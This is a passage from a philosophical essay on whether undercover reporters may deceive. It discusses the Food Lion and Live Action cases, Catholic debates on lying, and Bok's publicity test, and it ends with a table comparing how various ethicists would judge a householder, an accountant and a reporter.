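Dale and Barnett's applications are harder to defend than the householder's lie because they were applying to a company and certified that their applications were complete and truthful. Korsgaard says that her disguised philanthropist has no legal complaint against someone who lies to him, but she assumes that the lie happens outside an institution and that the liar has not sworn to its truth. Pruss also argues, in *Lying, Deception and Kant*, that a lie is worse than breaking a promise made in good faith. By that standard, the reporters betrayed Food Lion more seriously than the accountant betrayed her firm.

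### Innocent co-workers and mistaken suspicion

Niemeyer also criticised what the reporters did once they had the jobs. By his account, Barnett sold food she suspected was out of date to her own camera crew and tried to sell some to a customer. One of the reporters filmed a dirty meat grinder instead of cleaning it. He says they also baited other employees into saying and doing things that went against the company's food-handling practices.

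If he is right, Barnett was ready to do to a customer what she had come to expose. Baiting is wrong for a different reason, because the co-worker may lose her job over something she would not otherwise have done. It also produces poor evidence, since the film does not show what happens when no reporter is there.

Even an undercover reporter who baits nobody deceives everyone she works with, including some who have done nothing wrong and others who are only following a manager's orders. An article from GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, quotes the writer Janet Malcolm's description of the journalist as "a kind of confidence man" who gains people's trust and betrays them. The article considers this an exaggeration, but it does fit a reporter who befriends a colleague to get her on film.

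To justify deceiving his colleagues, the reporter has to argue that the danger to customers is serious enough, since he cannot appeal to what the managers did. He also has to keep the deception as small as he can. He could leave the camera off in the break room, avoid asking about people's private lives, and hide junior employees' faces in the broadcast. Afterwards he could tell his colleagues who he was and why he came. He owes them this explanation as a moral remainder, much more clearly than the householder owes one to the murderer.

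A reporter who suspects the wrong company may also struggle to discover his mistake. Suppose even a well-run shop breaks a hygiene rule on camera at random, once every twenty hours on average. In 45 hours, the chance of filming at least one breach is 1 − e^(−45/20), or about 0.89. So a reporter who expected wrongdoing would probably leave with film that seemed to confirm it. He should decide in advance what would clear the company, and his editor should ask how often the breaches happened and who ordered them.

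### The dispute over Live Action

In 2011 several Catholic philosophers argued about another undercover investigation. Live Action, an American anti-abortion group led by Lila Rose, had sent actors with hidden cameras into clinics run by Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other health care. According to the Yale Daily News, the actors posed as a pimp and a prostitute and asked how to get services for underage immigrant sex workers they claimed to manage. The philosophers discussed here all opposed abortion, so they disagreed only about the method.

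The philosopher Tollefsen (2011) objected that the actors had lied, and argued that Augustine and Aquinas were right to forbid all lies. In Augustine's time, Catholics were similarly lying to infiltrate a heretical sect, the Priscillianists, to defend the faith. Augustine asked how anyone could believe a teacher who thinks it is sometimes right to lie, since he might be lying as he teaches.

Augustine's question is a greater problem for the reporter than for the householder, who asks nobody to believe him once the murderer has gone. A reporter who lied to get a story then asks the public to trust his account of it. Film helps, but viewers see only what he chose to show them. He could address this by releasing the full recordings and explaining whom he lied to and why.

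Christopher Kaczor defended Live Action in the online journal Public Discourse (2011). The first edition of the Catechism, the Catholic Church's summary of its teaching, defined lying as misleading someone who has a right to the truth. By that definition the actors might not have lied, though Kaczor granted that the second edition dropped this condition. He added that some early Christian writers, such as John Chrysostom, permitted lies that save a life. Since he believed abortion kills a human being, he thought their view could justify the actors' lies.

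Kaczor also thought Live Action could have managed without lying. An actor could have begun "Let's say I was a pimp" and left the employee to draw the wrong conclusion. His more general complaint was that Tollefsen's principles would rule out too much, including police stings, spying and the infiltration of terrorist cells.

Replying to his critics in Public Discourse (2011), Tollefsen accepted that such work is wrong when it involves lying, however hard it would be to give up. He rejected the definition of lying based on a right to the truth, using a hypothetical case in which he gambles away $500 of his family's money and tells his wife and ten-year-old son that he gave it to charity. Only his wife has a right to know, but he has plainly lied to both. He also thought that hypothetical questions would not have kept the actors from lying, because they had dressed and behaved to tell the staff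 that they were a pimp and a prostitute.

Tollefsen's main argument is that every lie damages the liar's integrity and her community with other people. Someone who gives a stranger directions to a theatre tells him where it is and also reveals what she believes, which creates a brief community between them. A liar says one thing and believes another, so she deliberately divides herself. Tollefsen holds that nobody may intentionally damage a basic good such as integrity, even to save a life, because there is no common measure for comparing the two.

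Without a common scale, however, nobody can show that integrity matters more than the life, either. Tollefsen's argument therefore depends on the claim that we may never intentionally damage a basic good. In a later review of his book in Public Discourse, the reviewer considers whether a liar might give up some integrity as a donor gives up a kidney, and replies that a donor remains healthy with one kidney, whereas a lie damages integrity itself. But someone who lies once to a murderer may also have all the integrity she needs, so the reply is more convincing about people who lie for a living.

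Robert George, who had written a book with Tollefsen, agreed with him that lying is intrinsically wrong. First Things' *Deception and the Pro-Life Movement* quotes George as saying he could defend Live Action's tactics only by arguing that they were not lies.

Janet Smith, another Catholic scholar, defended some false assertions. She compared telling a Nazi the truth to returning a loaded weapon to a madman. Tollefsen and Pruss replied in *The Case Against False Assertions*, published in First Things, that someone who refuses to return the weapon has not asked the madman to trust her, while a liar asks for trust in order to betray it. They would let an army put up an empty tent to fool the enemy, because putting up a tent is not an assertion.

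This distinction is hard to apply to disguises. When Upton Sinclair investigated Chicago's meatpackers for his 1906 novel *The Jungle*, he said he could go anywhere in the yards by carrying a dinner pail. A biographer says he also told a few simple lies. The pail seems as innocent as the tent, but Tollefsen counted the Live Action actors' costumes as part of their lie, so he would need to explain why a worker's dinner pail is different.

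Another contributor to Public Discourse (2011) supported Tollefsen by asking where a permission to deceive would end. An opponent of abortion might win an election by pretending to support it, and someone infiltrating a terrorist group might have to join in a murder to prove himself.

This worry applies much more to undercover work than to the householder's lie. That lie commits him to nothing further, but someone who lives or works among wrongdoers may have to behave as they do. A reporter can address this worry by deciding beforehand what he will refuse to do, even if refusing reveals who he is.

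### Could the deception be defended in public?

Sissela Bok proposed a test for anyone tempted to lie. Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, explains that Bok starts with a strong presumption against lying, because a liar benefits from other people's honesty without doing her share. To overcome it, a person asks whether there is a truthful alternative, what good and harm the lie would do, and how it would affect truthfulness in general. She then asks whether reasonable people would accept her reasons and, if possible, consults some of them, including people unlike herself. Bok thinks this is necessary because liars find good reasons too easily, while the people they deceive rarely accept them.

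Kant's publicity principle differs from Bok's test because it rules out only maxims that would be defeated if they were announced. A newspaper could publish its rules for going undercover without defeating them, because employers still would not know which applicant was the reporter. To pass Bok's test, the newspaper would also have to defend its rules to shop managers and meat wrappers.

Dale and Barnett had their superiors' approval, but those superiors wanted the story too. *An Overview of Undercover Investigations in Journalism and Political Activism* reports its authors' research, which found that the public tended to support such investigations regardless of party. That is some evidence that undercover work could pass Bok's test. But people answering a survey may imagine themselves watching the film rather than appearing in it.

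The chapter also notes that progressives might praise an investigation of the police but object to one of Planned Parenthood. Anyone who approves of an investigation can ask whether she would accept the same methods from people she disagrees with. Bok gives the example of a headhunter who invents unflattering rumours about job candidates to see how their referees react. The headhunter is proud of her method, but she has never imagined her own boss hearing such a rumour about her just before deciding whether to promote her.

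Bok's question about alternatives helps distinguish between some investigations that otherwise look alike. In 1887 Nellie Bly pretended to be insane and spent about ten days in a New York asylum for women. She found violent staff, severe cold, and foreign women whom the staff had taken for insane because nobody understood them. An official visitor would probably have seen much less, and few people would have believed the patients. Food Lion's former employees, by contrast, were willing to talk, and some appeared in ABC's programme. ABC could reply that film was harder to dismiss than former employees, whom viewers might have thought had a grudge, but its case for lying was still weaker than Bly's.

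### The effect on the deceiver

In the late 1880s an anonymous "Girl Reporter" for the *Chicago Times* pretended to be pregnant to find doctors who would perform illegal abortions. She wrote that she was becoming "somewhat of an adept at deceit" and that this "rather startled" her. She had talked so much about the pregnancy that she sometimes caught herself thinking as though it were real. Late in the investigation a doctor sternly refused to help her, and she wrote, "Don't prate of virtue to me."

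Aristotle would not be surprised that she became good at lying. But it startled her, which suggests that she had not come to like it. Her pretence may also have taught her something, because she apparently set out to expose scoundrels and ended up sharing some of the anger of the women who went to them.

Tollefsen, in *Lying and Christian Ethics*, mentions John le Carré's novels, in which a lifetime of deception damages spies' characters and friendships. He and Pruss also suggest that lying may have harmed the Jesuit missionaries who had to deceive their persecutors. Novels and conjectures are weak evidence that deception usually harms the deceiver. Still, an editor could reasonably limit how long a reporter stays undercover, and should wonder about one who volunteers for every undercover assignment.

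### The three cases compared

Kantians disagree with one another about lying, as do virtue ethicists, and Tollefsen cites J. L. A. Garcia as defending an absolute ban from within virtue ethics. The table covers cases in which both companies are endangering people, the accountant has already tried the regulator, and the reporter has good evidence, no honest alternative and some innocent co-workers. Most of these philosophers did not discuss such cases, so many of the verdicts are inferred from their principles.

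| Position | The householder lies to the murderer | The accountant leaks the records | The reporter takes a job under a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | Wrong, because he owes everyone truthfulness. | Unsettled. She tells no lie, and the danger may be a stronger ground than her promise. | Wrong, because he lies to get a contract and his employer cannot agree to the deception. |
| Korsgaard | Right, because he resists deceit or force and helps his friend. | Permissible only if she breaks no perfect duty, since the duty to help comes second. | Doubtful towards dishonest managers, because he sought them out. Wrong towards co-workers who deceive nobody. |
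| Shiffrin | A brief false answer is permissible, because nobody could rightly tell the murderer where the friend is. | No objection based on lying, because the records are true. She must still justify breaking her promise. | Wrong, because people need to rely on one another's word, even when dealing with wrongdoers. |
| Cholbi | Right, because he defends an innocent person. | The need to protect customers supports her, but his argument concerns lies rather than promises. | Perhaps permissible towards the managers, to protect customers. Harder to defend towards co-workers, who threaten nobody. |
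| Aquinas | Wrong, though a minor sin, because a good purpose cannot make a lie good. | Permissible if circumstances have changed since she promised, because she has not lied. | Wrong, because he misrepresents himself in words and actions. |
| MacIntyre | Right, because the murderer is an aggressor and a lie is the least harmful defence. | His rule favours honesty with the customers but does not settle how much her promise binds her. | Wrong towards innocent co-workers, because he permits lies only to aggressors. |
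| Hursthouse | Right, if a virtuous person would lie to save the friend. | Right, if a virtuous person would put the warning before the promise. She should regret breaking her word. | Can be right, if a virtuous person would see no better way. He owes his co-workers an explanation. |
| Slote | Right, if his motives are good, such as concern for his friend. | Acceptable if she cares about the customers, but not if she acts from spite. | Acceptable if he cares about the public, but not if he is indifferent to the people he deceives. |
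| Swanton | Right if it keeps the friend safe, because it then hits its target. | Right if it makes the customers safer and is virtuous overall. | Right only if it protects the public and his treatment of co-workers does not make it vicious overall. |
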